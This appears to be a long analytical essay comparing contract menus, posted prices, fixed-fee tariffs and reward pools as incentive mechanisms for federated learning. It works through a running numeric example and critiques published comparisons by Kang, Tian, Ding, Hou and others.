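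To test the menu, Kang and colleagues simulated 100 devices training on handwritten digits and plotted what devices of types 2, 4, 6 and 8 would earn from different packages. Each type earned the most from the package designed for it, and none made a loss. This confirms that the algebra works, but it doesn't show whether real phones would choose this way, because the simulated devices' costs came from the same formulas as the menu. Kang and colleagues also report a higher profit than under a Stackelberg price, a comparison that the next section examines.

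### When the solution breaks the ranking

The usual method is to solve for the contributions without requiring better types to contribute more, and then check whether they do. They always do with two types in the running example, but the check can fail with three or more types.

For any number of types, the running example has a simple formula. Let p be a type's share, P the combined share of all better types, and c′ the cost of the next better type. The best contribution, before the check, is

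q = 12 / (c + (P/p)(c − c′))

The second term in the denominator reflects the rents that a package creates for better types. It is large when the package could attract many devices but is meant for few.

Suppose that 60% of devices have c = 1, 10% have c = 2 and 30% have c = 3. The formula gives contributions of 12, 1.5 and 2.25. The middle type would contribute less than the worst type, because its package is meant for only 10% of devices but adds to the rent of the 60% with c = 1.

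If the server calculated this menu's payments in the usual way, a low-cost device would keep 3.66 from its own package but 5.06 from the one meant for the worst type. It would therefore take the worst type's package and supply 2.25 units instead of 12. The constraints between neighbouring packages all hold, but unless better types do more work, they don't stop a device from choosing a package further away.

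The server fixes this by merging the packages that are out of order. It offers the two higher-cost types one package, sized to suit both. The payment must cover the cost to a device with c = 3, which is 3q²/2, so a low-cost device could take the package and make a profit of q². The best shared size is 2 units for a payment of 6, and the larger package becomes 12 units for 76. If a merged package is still out of order with a neighbour, the server merges those two as well and checks again.

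Economists call this *ironing* or bunching. In *Contracting for Information* (2026), an economics paper on a similar problem, the most efficient type always gets its own package. The same holds in the running example, because the lowest-cost type has no better type whose rent would be a reason to reduce its contribution.

Kang and colleagues state that the ranking holds automatically when types are uniformly distributed. For this to be true, "uniformly distributed" must mean more than that the types are equally common. If three equally common types have costs of 1, 2 and 2.1, the formula for the running example gives contributions of 12, 4 and 5.2, which again puts the last two in the wrong order. Evenly spaced costs, such as 1, 2 and 3, would avoid the problem.

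A budget limit can also disturb the order. *Blockchain based secure and truthful entity participation scheme* describes a menu that merges packages when this happens.

### Several private facts at once

Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya distinguish contracts based on one characteristic of a device from multi-dimensional contracts, which use several. The number of device types grows quickly with each added characteristic. For example, three private characteristics with ten possible values each make 1,000 types and a million constraints.

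The problem stays manageable if the facts can be combined into one ranking. This is easy when they all add to the cost of each unit of data. A device whose energy costs 3 per unit and whose loss of privacy costs 2 will choose the same package as one with costs of 1 and 4, because both total 5. The server only has to rank devices by this total, which reduces the million constraints to 1,000. Packages can also include other terms, such as a joining time, which a later section covers.

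#### Data coverage and effort

A contract can look multi-dimensional when only one fact is hidden from the start. *A Contract Theory based Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes data quality and effort as two private types, but only data quality is hidden from the start. The device chooses its effort after seeing the pay, so the server can predict effort from the data quality and the package.

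In this model, θ measures how much of the range of possible data a device's own data covers. Each package has a registration fee F and a reward R, which the server pays only if the device's model passes an accuracy test. A device that makes effort e passes with probability θe and has an effort cost of ce²/2, with the same c for all devices. Its expected payoff is

θeR − F − ce²/2

The device's best effort is e = θR/c, which gives it a payoff of (θR)²/(2c) − F. Only θ is still private information. Devices with better coverage gain more from a higher reward, so they choose packages with higher rewards and higher fees, and the server can reduce the constraints as before.

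Tian and colleagues conclude that every type's reward should equal V, the value to the server of a model that passes that type's test. The server's profit would then consist entirely of fees. This would be right if the server knew the types, but with hidden types it is right only for the best one. Their solution ignores the effect of one type's reward on the fees that the server can charge better types. Solving the problem with their own constraints gives

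R = V / (1 + (P/p)(θ′² − θ²)/θ²)

where θ′ belongs to the next better type, and p and P are shares as before. The server should reduce the rewards of all the other types for the same reason that it cuts the high-cost package from 6 units to 4.

The mistake has little effect in their example, which has ten equally common types with θ between 0.790 and 0.835. The worst type's reward should be about 10% lower than they calculate, and the second-best type's about 1% lower. The error would matter more if the devices' data differed more.

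In experiments with handwritten digits and small photographs, a single round of training produced a more accurate model with this contract than with equal rewards. Accuracy was highest when the server also gave more weight to models from devices with higher rewards. In the digit experiment, the best type had 16 times as much data as the worst. Some of the improvement may come from a weak baseline, because the comparison schemes gave every model equal weight, whereas standard federated averaging gives more weight to devices with more data.

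#### Training cost and delay

In *Incentive Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Multi-Dimensional Private Information* (Ding, Fang and Huang, 2020), each device has a training cost c per unit of data and a delay d in sending its update. The total training time is fixed, and the server waits for the slowest device it has hired, so longer delays mean fewer rounds.

The server sets a deadline for each round and offers packages that each pair an amount of data with a payment. The deadline excludes the slower devices, and delay no longer matters among the rest, so the server can rank them by training cost and calculate payments in the usual way. The server still has to choose the deadline.

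To answer it, Ding and colleagues calculate the server's lowest possible total cost if it hired only one type. This total includes both the pay and the remaining error in the model. It is a weighted sum of d and the cube root of c. The cube root appears because the server buys less data when data costs more, so its total cost rises more slowly than c. The sum gives a single ranking, and lower is better. In their main simulation, the two weights are almost exactly equal, so adding the two numbers is enough:

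| Type | Cube root of training cost | Delay | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.6 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| B | 2.1 | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| C | 7.1 | 1.3 | 8.4 |
| D | 3.6 | 7.5 | 11.1 |
| E | 5.6 | 8.5 | 14.1 |

Type A ranks first although B trains more cheaply and C responds faster.

Ding and colleagues then compare three information settings. With *complete information*, the server knows every device's type. It hires only type A and pays exactly what the work costs. According to their formula, its total cost in the simulation is about 2,770.

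With *weakly incomplete information*, the server knows how many devices of each type there are, but not which is which. Its cost is the same, because it can offer one package that covers type A's costs, with a deadline that type A can just meet. Types B, D and E are too slow, and type C would lose money. No device earns a rent, because any device that was fast enough and could train at lower cost than A would have ranked first.

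In the running example, by contrast, hidden types reduce the server's profit from 54 to 48. There the server wants work from both types because each extra unit from a device costs more than the last. In Ding and colleagues' model, the cost per unit of data is constant and one type can supply all the data, so the server has no reason to hire a second type.

With *strongly incomplete information*, the server knows the total number of devices and the probability that a device belongs to each type, but not how many of each type there are. An offer aimed only at type A might attract nobody. With five equally likely types and ten devices, this would happen about 11% of the time. In the simulation, having no data costs the server about 15 times as much as the whole task would cost with complete information, so it's worth paying more to avoid that risk.

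The best menu is hard to calculate in this setting, so Ding and colleagues propose a simpler one that offers a single package to a chosen group of types and nothing to the rest. The deadline has to suit the slowest type in the group, and the pay has to cover the group's highest training cost, so types in the group with lower training costs earn a rent. In the simulation, this menu costs the server nearly the same as the best one.

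The best group of types can leave out a higher-ranked one. With only three devices, the server makes its offer to A, B, D and E but not to C, which ranks third. Including C instead of E would shorten the deadline from 8.5 to 7.5, but the pay would have to cover C's much higher training cost, and the relevant sum would rise from 14.1 to 14.6. As the number of devices grows, the risk of attracting nobody disappears. The server can then return to hiring type A alone, and the extra cost of strongly incomplete information falls to zero.

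Ding and colleagues report that their contracts reduce the server's cost by up to 73.72% compared with a uniform contract. The uniform contract sets its deadline for type E and its pay for type C, which gives a sum of 15.6, although no device has both E's delay and C's training cost. Replacing 15.6 with type A's 4.1 accounts for the entire saving. The saving therefore comes from hiring only the best type instead of everyone, which requires only one package. When they trained an image classifier with 500 devices, the saving was up to 46% with ten local updates per round and 37% with fifty.

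The server can hire only one type without making the trained model worse because Ding and colleagues assume that all devices draw their data from the same distribution. If type A devices belonged to people who write differently from everyone else, a keyboard model trained only on their data would work less well for other users. The server would then have to pay slower or more expensive devices as well, and not knowing each device's type would start to cost it money.

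## What a menu gains over a price

In the running example, the best menu earns the server 48 per device, and the best posted price earns 27. With the same information, the best menu always earns at least as much as the best price. How much more it earns depends heavily on whether the price can come with a fixed fee.

### Why the best menu never earns less

The best menu earns the server at least as much as any posted price, because a menu can reproduce the outcome of that price. At a posted price, each type of device chooses an amount of work and receives a total payment. The server can offer only these pairs of work and payment as a menu. Each device is willing to take its own package, since it chose that package over doing no work at the posted price, so the menu meets the participation constraint. It also meets the incentive constraint, since each device could have done another type's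 amount of work for that type's pay and chose not to. The menu therefore buys the same work for the same money.

In the running example, the price of 6 becomes a menu of 6 units for 36 and 3 units for 18, which earns the server 27, as the price did. The high-cost device keeps 9 from its package, so the server can cut both payments by 9 and both types of device will still take part. This raises its profit to 36. A low-cost device then keeps 9 from the larger package and would keep 4.5 from the smaller one, so the server can cut the larger payment by another 4.5 and earn 38.25. To reach 48, it has to change the amounts of work to 12 and 4 units.

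By the same reasoning, a price with bonuses, fees or limits on quantity can't beat the best menu either. *Sampling and Representation Complexity of Revenue Maximization* (2014) gives the general result for a seller and a buyer, known as the taxation principle. Any scheme in which the buyer has no reason to lie about what it wants is equivalent to a choice from a menu.

The proof assumes that the server has the same information in both cases and can measure each device's work, and that each device chooses what is best for itself. It does not cover a server whose estimates are wrong; that case is in the next section. It also does not extend directly to a reward pool, where a device's pay depends on what other devices do.

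The server must also be free to offer as many packages as there are types. Suppose that ten equally common types have whole-number costs from c = 1 to c = 10. The best price is still 6, and it earns the server 10.5 per device. The best menu of ten packages earns 15.4, but the best single package earns only 7.2, so a server limited to one package would do better with a price.

A menu sometimes does no better than a single price. Suppose each device can supply at most one unit, at a constant cost of 4 per unit for half the devices and 6 for the rest. The server could ask the high-cost devices for a fraction x of a unit and pay them 6x. To stop low-cost devices from taking that offer, it would have to pay them 4 + 2x for a full unit. Raising x earns the server 6 per unit on each high-cost device and loses it 2 per unit on each low-cost one, whatever the value of x. The server should therefore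 raise x to 1, which turns the menu into a single price of 6. In the original example, a menu does better because each extra unit costs a device more than the last.

*Screening Under Competition* (2026) finds that posting a price for a single item can also be best when several firms compete for the same customer. Under a condition on how customers' tastes are distributed, this is equivalent to a firm's best reply to any menus its rivals offer. Most menu designs for federated learning assume a single server. With several servers, a device's payoff from declining one server's contract depends on the others' offers, so the participation constraint no longer compares the contract's payoff with zero.

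### Adding a fixed deduction to the price

A server that posts a price per unit overpays for the first units of work. It can recover some of the excess by paying p per unit and subtracting a fixed amount F from the total, an arrangement economists call a *two-part tariff*. Tian and colleagues propose a similar contract, in which a device pays a registration fee before it can earn a reward.

The deduction is the same however much a device works, so a device that joins still supplies p/c units. Before the deduction it makes a profit of p²/(2c), which is p²/4 for a high-cost device. That is the most the server can deduct without losing the high-cost devices. Adding it to the server's profit from a posted price gives

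0.75p(12 − p) + p²/4 = 9p − p²/2

The best price is now 9, with a deduction of 20.25, and the server earns 40.5. A low-cost device supplies 9 units for 60.75, and a high-cost device supplies 4.5 units for 20.25. (The server could also deduct so much that only low-cost devices join, but it would then earn at most 36.)

If the server had kept the price at 6 and deducted 9, it would have earned 36. It gains the other 4.5 by raising the price. With only a posted price, the server keeps the price low because it would pay any increase on every unit. With a deduction, it recovers part of the extra pay, so it can afford a price that brings in more work.

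Device owners might object to a scheme in which anyone who did one unit of work would owe the server 11.25. The server can avoid this by paying nothing for the first 2.25 units and 9 for each unit after that. Devices would still choose the same amounts of work and receive the same pay.

### Where the menu's lead comes from

The table gives averages per device, except for the contributions.

| Scheme | Low-cost device supplies | High-cost device supplies | Server earns | Devices keep | Total gain |
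|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 6 | 6 | 3 | 27 | 13.5 | 40.5 |
| Price of 9, deduction of 20.25 | 9 | 4.5 | 40.5 | 10.1 | 50.6 |
| Menu | 12 | 4 | 48 | 4 | 52 |
| Full information | 12 | 6 | 54 | 0 | 54 |

The server earns 21 more with the menu than with the posted price, and 13.5 of this, or 64%, comes from the deduction. The deduction doesn't require the server to treat the types differently, since both face the same rate and fee. Only the remaining 7.5 comes from setting separate terms for each type.

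Part of that 7.5 is available without fixed packages. The server could let each device choose between a price of 12 with a deduction of 63 and a price of 6 with a deduction of 9. Low-cost devices are indifferent between the two offers and would take the first, high-cost devices would take the second, and the server would earn 45. Gaining the last 3 requires a limit on quantity, which a fixed package provides. Without that limit, a low-cost device that takes the offer meant for high-cost devices can do 6 units, twice as much as a high-cost device would, which makes the offer more tempting to low-cost devices.

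Limits on quantity matter in other settings too. *Complex Menus in Discriminatory Pricing* (2026) studies a seller whose buyers' benefits rise linearly with quantity. For almost all distributions of buyers, a simple two-part tariff cannot exactly match the best menu. To match it, the seller would need an infinite list of two-part tariffs, each with a cap on quantity. A simple tariff might still come close.

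Devices do worse under the menu, keeping 4 on average compared with 13.5 under the posted price. Of the server's extra 21, 11.5 is new value from more efficient work, and the other 9.5 comes out of the devices' earnings. In the final step, from the price with a deduction to the menu, the server gains 7.5 but the total rises by only about 1.4.

High-cost devices keep 9 under the posted price and nothing under the menu or the price with a deduction. Low-cost devices keep 20.25 under the price with a deduction, 18 under the posted price and 8 under the menu. An organisation that wanted owners to join willingly might well prefer the price with a deduction to the menu, even though it would earn less.

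### Kang and colleagues' comparison

In the best-known comparison in federated learning, Kang and colleagues simulated 100 devices of ten equally likely types, with a limit of 10,000 on total rewards. They compared their menu with a Stackelberg model from research on wireless energy. For any given number of types, the menu earned the server more. The Stackelberg model earned more with knowledge of the devices' types than without it.

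Their explanation is that a server with no competitors can extract more from the devices by offering only a limited set of packages, whereas devices in the Stackelberg model are free to choose what suits them best. This is partly right, because under a price a device can choose any quantity, and the server cannot remove the choices that leave the device a large surplus. But devices also choose what suits them best from a menu, and a short menu is not an advantage in itself. In the same simulation, the server's profit rose as the number of types and packages increased. A menu helps the server by letting it set the total payment for each quantity separately.

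Kang and colleagues also wrongly attribute the higher profit of the informed Stackelberg model to the server's ability to reduce the devices' gains to zero. A price doesn't do this even if the server knows every cost, as the running example showed. If the server could set the devices' gains to zero and choose the best amounts of work, it would earn the full-information benchmark, which no menu could beat.

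It is also hard to tell whether the price was a strong baseline for this comparison. The original model prices energy, and a unit of energy is worth the same to the buyer whoever supplies it. Kang and colleagues buy processor speed, which saves more time on a device with poor data because that device makes more passes. A uniform price that was best for energy may not be best for speed. They don't report how they adapted the price to the new task, whether they optimised it again, or whether they applied the same limit on rewards.

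The simulation also gives each device a fixed cost of 20 for sending its update. The menu covers this cost directly, whereas a price per unit of speed has to be set high enough to cover it. A fixed payment of 20 plus a price for speed would have been a fairer alternative to compare with the menu. Here the fixed part might be paid to the device instead of deducted.

The best menu can't do worse than a price on equal terms, so the simulation could only have shown the size of the gain. Kang and colleagues graph the profits but do not state the difference. *Towards Secure Blockchain-enabled Internet of Vehicles* presents an almost identical comparison with the same explanation, so the two results are not independent evidence.

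### The original comparison

The wireless study is more informative. *Incentive Mechanism Design for Wireless Energy Harvesting-Based Internet of Things* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2017) models a buyer that pays other operators' transmitters to charge a sensor by radio. The buyer benefits from a faster data connection, and each transmitter's cost rises with the square of the energy it sends. A transmitter's type combines its energy cost with the quality of its link to the sensor. The buyer knows how common each type is but not which transmitter has which type.

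Hou and colleagues compare a menu with a price, optimising each for a buyer with the same knowledge. They let the buyer set a different price for each type, but the best prices were equal. With two transmitters and five types, they report that the menu achieved more than 85% of the full-information optimum when types were hidden, and the price generally less than 50%. Even if the buyer knew every type, the price achieved less than 75%, which is still below what the menu achieved with hidden types.

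They conclude that what the buyer can offer matters more than what it knows. The same is true in the running example, where a server with a posted price gains nothing by learning the devices' costs. Switching to a menu gains it 21, and learning the costs would then add 6 more.

In one respect, the running example suits a price better than the wireless model does. Each unit is always worth 12, so the best price doesn't depend on which devices are present. In the wireless model, energy is worth less when there is already plenty of it, and an uninformed buyer can't adjust its price to the mix of transmitters present. The price did worse as the number of transmitters grew from two to ten.

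The reported figure of less than 75% can't be a share of maximum social welfare, meaning the combined gain of the buyer and the transmitters, although Hou and colleagues present their percentages that way. In their model, the best price for an informed buyer always achieves at least 75% of that maximum, because the transmitters' costs at this price are at most a quarter of the buyer's benefit and the maximum welfare is no larger than that benefit. In the running example both limits hold exactly. The benefit and the maximum welfare are both 54, and the cost is 13.5, so welfare at this price is 40.5.

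The figures look more like the buyer's profit than social welfare. In the running example, the server earns 50% of the full-information benchmark with the price and 89% with the menu, close to what Hou and colleagues report. Measured by total gain, the shares are 75% and 96%, a much smaller difference. *A Contract-based Incentive Mechanism for Energy Harvesting-based Internet of Things* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the study, again gives 85% for the menu and 50% for a uniform price chosen to maximise the buyer's profit, and also describes these figures as social welfare. Neither version tests a price with a fixed deduction.

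### Smaller gains elsewhere

Estimates from a real market are much lower. *An Empirical Analysis of Optimal Nonlinear Pricing in Business-to-Business Markets* (2023) uses data from one firm. The best *nonlinear* scheme, in which the price per unit varies with quantity, would raise the firm's profit by about 5.2%. The best single price would earn almost as much as the firm's existing nonlinear scheme. Setting terms with full knowledge of each customer would more than double profit. The best nonlinear scheme recovers only about 7.1% of the profit gap between a single price and full knowledge, compared with 78% for the menu in the running example.

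The study also estimates that customers as a group would gain 10.2% from nonlinear pricing compared with a single price, although some would lose. So the other side doesn't always lose when a menu replaces a single price, although devices do in the running example. The study covers a firm selling goods rather than a server buying training, and its results come from a demand model fitted to the firm's data, not from a trial of new prices. Still, they give reason to doubt that the large gains in simulations would carry over to real devices, whose costs nobody has measured in this way.

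The gap also varies when effort is hidden. Dütting and colleagues give an example in which the buyer sees only the result of the work. The buyer earns 3 with the best *linear contract*, which pays a fixed share of the result, and 3.5 with the best contract of any form. In the worst cases, the best contract earns the buyer *n* times as much as the best linear one, where *n* is the number of actions the worker can choose from. Those cases need many actions whose costs and rewards differ enormously.

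### Checking a published comparison

The running example shows how much each of five choices can change the apparent advantage of a menu.

1. Does the server have the same information under both schemes? With hidden costs, the menu earns 78% more than the price. If a paper gave only the menu's server full information, the lead would be 100%. The bias can also favour one kind of price over another, as in the comparison of individual and uniform prices by Luo and colleagues.

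2. Do both schemes have the same budget? The menu pays devices 48 on average, and the price pays them 27. If the server could spend only 27 per device, its best menu would be 9 units for 45 and 3 units for 9, which earns 45. Most of the menu's lead survives here, but a tighter budget might matter more in another model.

3. Did anyone optimise the price? Against a badly chosen price of 3 or 9, which earns 20.25, the same menu would appear to earn 137% more. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Carpe Diem*, report that a time-aware contract is more efficient than a price per unit of effort, but they set that price at 2.4 and do not describe it as optimised.

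4. Can the price include a fixed fee or payment? Once the server can deduct a fixed amount, the menu's lead falls from 78% to 19%. This is the comparison that shows what separate packages for each type are worth, and neither Kang and colleagues nor Hou and colleagues make it.

5. Whose gain does the paper count? The menu raises the server's profit by 78% but the total gain by only 28%, and it cuts what devices keep by 70%. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya observe that contracts in federated learning aim more at the server's benefit than at collective welfare. A paper that reports only the server's profit leaves out the effect on the people it hopes to attract. Luo and colleagues report both sides, and in their experiments the devices' total gain was higher under individual prices than under either of the simpler schemes.

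## Which scheme fits which conditions

The figures of 48 for the menu and 27 for the price assume that the server knows how many types of device there are and exactly what each type's work costs. Few servers would know this, so the choice of scheme depends a good deal on which of their estimates are likely to be wrong.

### When the estimates are wrong

A contract menu loses little when the assumed share of each device type is wrong. If only 20% of devices have low costs, the menu built for 50% earns 38.4 per device, while the best menu for those shares would earn 40. That best menu would offer 12 units for 86.2 and 5.3 units for 28.4. A price of 6 would earn 21.6.

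This menu earns 64 from a low-cost device and 32 from a high-cost one, while the price earns 36 and 18, so the menu earns more whatever the true shares are. The server would need a much more lopsided estimate to do worse than the price. For example, a menu built for 95% low-cost devices shrinks the smaller package to about 0.6 units, and would earn only 19.6 if the true share were 20%.

A device type that the menu was not designed for is a bigger problem. A device with c = 3 refuses both packages, since even the smaller one pays 16 for work that costs the device 24. At a price of 6 it still supplies 2 units, which earns the server 12. It also refuses the price of 9 with a deduction of 20.25. But the menu earns much more than the price of 6 from the other devices. If those remain evenly split, devices with c = 3 would have to make up about 64% of the total before the price of 6 earned more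 overall.

Under a contract menu, the server's profit falls most when it underestimates devices' costs. If every device's cost is 1% higher than the server's estimate, the high-cost half of the devices stay out and the low-cost half switch to the smaller package of 4 units, which cuts the server's profit from 48 to 16. Under a Stackelberg price of 6, the same error makes each device work only about 1% less.

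The last column of the table shows the results of the precaution suggested earlier, paying more than the formulas require. Both payments are 10% higher, at 88 and 17.6.

| What is true | Price of 6 | Original menu | Menu paying 10% more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates are correct | 27 | 48 | 43.2 |
| 20% of devices have low costs | 21.6 | 38.4 | 35.5 |
| A third of devices have c = 3 | 22 | 32 | 28.8 |
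| All costs are 1% higher | 26.7 | 16 | 43.2 |
| All costs are 10% higher | 24.5 | 16 | 43.2 |

The extra pay costs the server 4.8 per device when its estimates are right, which seems a small price for protection against underestimating devices' costs. Overestimating them does no such damage. If all costs were 10% lower than estimated, devices would still choose the packages meant for them, and the server would still earn 48 from the original menu.

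Real devices of the same type would also differ slightly in cost. If half of each type had costs just above the estimate and half just below, profit under the original menu would fall by a third, to about 32. That is still more than the profit under the price.

The simulations in *Blockchain based secure and truthful entity participation scheme* reportedly show that its contracts are robust to changes in the parameters. Such a test is informative only if the packages stay fixed while the costs change, because no device will refuse if the server recalculates the menu for each new set of costs.

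### Several private facts

A posted price can handle devices that differ in several private characteristics. Each device compares the price with its own costs, whatever they consist of, and the server needs to know only how much work devices will do at a given price. Tian and colleagues write that Stackelberg methods can handle only one private characteristic, but that limit does not apply to posted prices.

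In the earlier case, joining costs each low-cost device an extra 10. Under the original menu these devices stay out, and the server earns 16. At a price of 6 per unit, a low-cost device still makes 8 after the joining cost, so it supplies its 6 units and the server earns 27 as before. If the server knew about the joining cost, it could offer 12 units for 82 and about 4.5 units for 20, and earn 47.8. So a menu can still work when devices have a second piece of private information, as long as the server has allowed for it.

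Published Stackelberg schemes include several device characteristics. Zhan, Li and colleagues, in *A Learning-based Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning*, give each device one cost per unit of data for computing and another for communication. Only the sum of the two affects how much data the device uses. Zeng, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning*, describe a Stackelberg scheme for distributed computing that combines each worker's speed, start-up time and cost into a single measure. When the server does not know each worker's type, the scheme needs an incentive constraint for every pair of types, as a contract menu does.

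The criticism has some merit if the goal is to treat devices differently. With a uniform price, the server cannot pay more for rare data than for common data that costs the same to process. Luo and colleagues' individual prices allow this, but they require the server to have information about each device's characteristics in advance.

Most contracts also reduce several facts about a device to one. Zeng and colleagues describe a contract for drones whose travelling, sensing, computing and transmitting costs are private. It combines the sensing and computing costs into one ranking and covers travelling and transmitting with a fixed payment. Tian and colleagues' "two-dimensional" contract ranks devices by data quality alone.

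The number of private facts about each device is a poor reason to prefer a contract menu. If devices may have costs that the server's model leaves out, a plain price is safer.

### When devices affect one another

In the running example, the server values each device's work separately. If it instead waits for the slowest device, extra speed from the others is wasted, and the ranking of the schemes changes completely.

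Suppose that q is speed, and that each device's participation is worth 12 times the speed of the slowest device in the round. With more than a few devices, both types will almost always be present. Under the original menu, the slowest device runs at 4, so each device is worth 48 to the server. The average payment is also 48, so the server earns nothing. At a price of 6, the slowest device runs at 3 and the server earns 9 per device. The best price, 4, earns 12 per device. A single package of 6 units for 36 earns 36 per device, because every device runs at the same speed and the server doesn't pay for speed it can't use.

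A server that cannot ignore stragglers should therefore set a common requirement, such as the deadline in the contracts of Ding and colleagues.

Devices also affect one another's payoffs when they share a reward pool. In simulations by Zhan and colleagues, increasing the number of devices from two to ten raised the server's payoff from about 3.2 to 7.2 but cut the average device's payoff by 94.8%. This is close to the 96% drop that the pool formula gives when costs are equal and the pool R stays the same size, since each of n devices then keeps R/n². In the simulations the pool grew somewhat, which offset a little of the drop.

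A pool suits a server with a fixed budget when several devices are likely to compete for it. With ten devices in the running example, the menu could cost the server between 160 and 800, depending on how many devices have low costs. A price of 6 would cost between 180 and 360. A pool of 270 would cost exactly 270, but the amount of work it would buy is uncertain.

### What a choice reveals

Papers on contracts often describe menus as *self-revealing*, because a device shows its type by choosing a package. Zeng and colleagues add that how much the choice reveals depends on how finely the menu divides the types. For example, a menu of two packages sorts devices into two groups, plus those that decline.

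The server can learn more about devices' costs from a posted price than from the original menu. At a price of 6, a device with cost c supplies 6/c units, so a server that knows the shape of the cost curve can infer that a device supplying 4 units has a cost of exactly 1.5. Under the original menu, every device with a cost between 1 and 2 takes the smaller package, so the server cannot tell them apart. A reward pool reveals as much as a posted price, because a device's share of the work depends on its cost.

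A short menu exposes less about devices' costs than a price does, which is an advantage when the server doesn't need to learn individual costs. This matters if the cost is sensitive, for example because it reflects how much an owner minds losing privacy, or if the server will make another offer later and might use what it has learned to pay less. A device that expects lower pay later has a reason to work less now.

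### Who should keep the surplus

A contract menu suits a server operator who wants the highest profit and trusts their cost estimates. If the operator cares about the total gain, a Stackelberg price can do better, and it requires less information.

In the running example, a price of 12 per unit gives devices the full value of what they supply. They supply 12 and 6 units, as they would with full information, and the total gain is 54, compared with 52 for the menu. The server earns nothing at this price unless it also deducts a fixed amount from the payments.

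With a deduction of 27, the server earns 27 per device and a high-cost device keeps 9, the same as with a plain price of 6. A low-cost device keeps 45 instead of 18. A deduction of 30 would shift some of the low-cost devices' gain to the server, but high-cost devices would then keep only 6.

This arrangement seems to suit a public body or a group of hospitals that needs to cover its expenses but doesn't want to profit from its members. The organizer has to estimate what a unit is worth and how large a deduction the high-cost devices will accept, but not how common each type of device is.

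The order of moves also matters. Tu and colleagues point out that the leader in a Stackelberg game has an advantage because it can anticipate the followers' responses. In the scheme of Feng and colleagues, the devices set the prices and so had this advantage.

### Computing and explaining the terms

A posted price is easier for the server to calculate, but a menu may be easier for a device owner to understand. To respond well to a price, an owner has to calculate how much work to do. An owner offered a menu of 12 units of work for 80 or 4 units for 16 only has to weigh each payment against the trouble of doing the work. Software on the device could do either calculation if the owner trusted it with the decision.

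Long menus lose this advantage because owners are unlikely to compare fifty packages carefully. The last few packages also usually add little gain. Reward pools are the hardest scheme for owners because they also have to anticipate what other owners will do.

### Learning the terms by trial

A server with no estimates of the devices' costs can try a price, see how much work it gets, and adjust. In the running example, it could find the best price of 6 this way without learning any device's cost. A small pricing error would also reduce its earnings only slightly, since it still earns 26.25 at a price of 5 or 7.

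Zhan and colleagues do this for a reward pool with *deep reinforcement learning*, in which a neural network learns from the results of its own actions. In each training period, the server's network takes the last five pools and the amount of data each device used in response, and chooses the next pool. It then learns from the server's profit in that period. Each device has its own network, which chooses how much data to use. The devices' networks train against one another in a simulation before real training begins.

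In the main test, two devices had unit costs of 1.5 and 4. The server's network settled within 200 training episodes at the Stackelberg equilibrium, which is 4.5 by the formula for the best payment pool. When the cheaper device's cost rose to 3.5, the learned pool fell to about 2.5, again matching the formula. The learned pool earned more than choosing payments at random or repeating the best payment so far.

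These results show that the method can find the right answer without being given the costs, but not that it needs to be this elaborate. In the same model, the server could offer any pool and divide it by the total data it received to get the sum of the two costs. If it also knew what data was worth to it, it could calculate the best pool after that one trial. Reinforcement learning would be easier to justify if the server did not know the value of data, or if devices did not respond as the formula predicts, but the test included neither complication.

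The devices' practice is also demanding, because either someone has to build a simulation with realistic costs for every device, or each owner has to run a learning program against everyone else's. Zhan and colleagues think modern devices can handle the computation, but Zeng and colleagues describe the overhead as high. The model also assumes that no device joins or leaves, an assumption dropped in a later section.

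*Meta-Computing Enhanced Federated Learning in IIoT* (2025) applies a Stackelberg game to industrial equipment, with the server as leader and the machines as followers. Reinforcement learning finds both sides' strategies from past experience, without using private information.

Learning can also be combined with contracts. *Incentive Mechanism Design for Semi-Asynchronous Federated Learning Based on Contract Theory* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for *semi-asynchronous* training, in which the server updates the model without waiting for every device.

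Learning a menu should be harder than learning a price, because the server has to find several quantities and payments at once, and the best menu pays barely enough for devices to accept it. In the running example, if the server lowered its payments step by step, its profit would rise steadily to 48 and then drop to 16 after one step too many. The server should therefore start with generous payments, lower them slowly, and stop a little before devices begin to refuse or switch. This approach assumes that devices respond honestly to each offer, but owners who realised what the server was doing might refuse early to keep the payments high.

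### A pool above and a menu below

The two methods can also work together at different levels. In *A Hierarchical Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), organisations train a model for a server but do not have enough data, so they hire workers to collect more. The server announces a reward pool, which the organisations share in proportion to the data they use. Each organisation then offers its workers a menu of data quantities and payments.

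A worker's type is its willingness to collect data. More willing workers find collecting the same amount less tiring, and the organisation knows only how common each type is. Using a different method at each level makes sense because the hidden types are among the many workers at the bottom, while only a few organisations compete at the top and their main costs might be known.

The two levels have to be designed together, because the pool affects how much data an organisation wants and the menu determines what that data costs. Huang and colleagues argue that the usual way of solving a menu fails here because an organisation's share of the pool depends on its total data, so it can't choose each package separately.

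The scheme avoids this problem by requiring every worker in an organisation to bear the same fatigue. That fatigue level then determines all the packages, and more willing workers still collect more data. In the simulation, the most willing type collects about four times as much as the least willing. The algorithm finds the fatigue level by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. For one organisation, it started with 50, 25, 12.5 and 18.75, and settled near 13 after eleven steps.

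The equal-fatigue rule simplifies the calculation but lowers profit. In the running example, the best menu that imposes the same cost on both types offers about 8.2 units for 50.4 and 5.8 units for 33.6. It earns 42, compared with 48 for the best menu overall and 40.5 for a price with a deduction. The rule is also unnecessary. Since the pool share depends only on the total, an extra unit of data is worth the same whichever worker collects it. An organisation could guess that value, solve the menu in the usual way, and adjust the guess until the total was right, which is also a search over one number.

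A more serious problem lies in how the levels connect. When an organisation decides how much data to use, the formula treats the cost per unit as fixed. But to get more data, the organisation has to offer larger packages, which raises the cost of all its data. With the values in the simulation, and leaving aside a small constant cost, the last unit costs two-thirds more than the average one. Each organisation could therefore do better by buying less, so the outcome is not quite the equilibrium that Huang and colleagues describe.

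The simulations had five organisations, each with six to ten types of worker. In one test of the upper level alone, three of the five dropped out one after another because they could not compete. In another, raising one organisation's computing cost from 1.8 to 3.4 cut its payoff from 1.38 to 0.49 and increased its rival's from 2.0 to 2.49, even though the rival also used less data. These payoffs fit the pool formula only if the fixed communication cost of 4 listed in the set-up is left out. With that cost, both organisations would have lost money and withdrawn.

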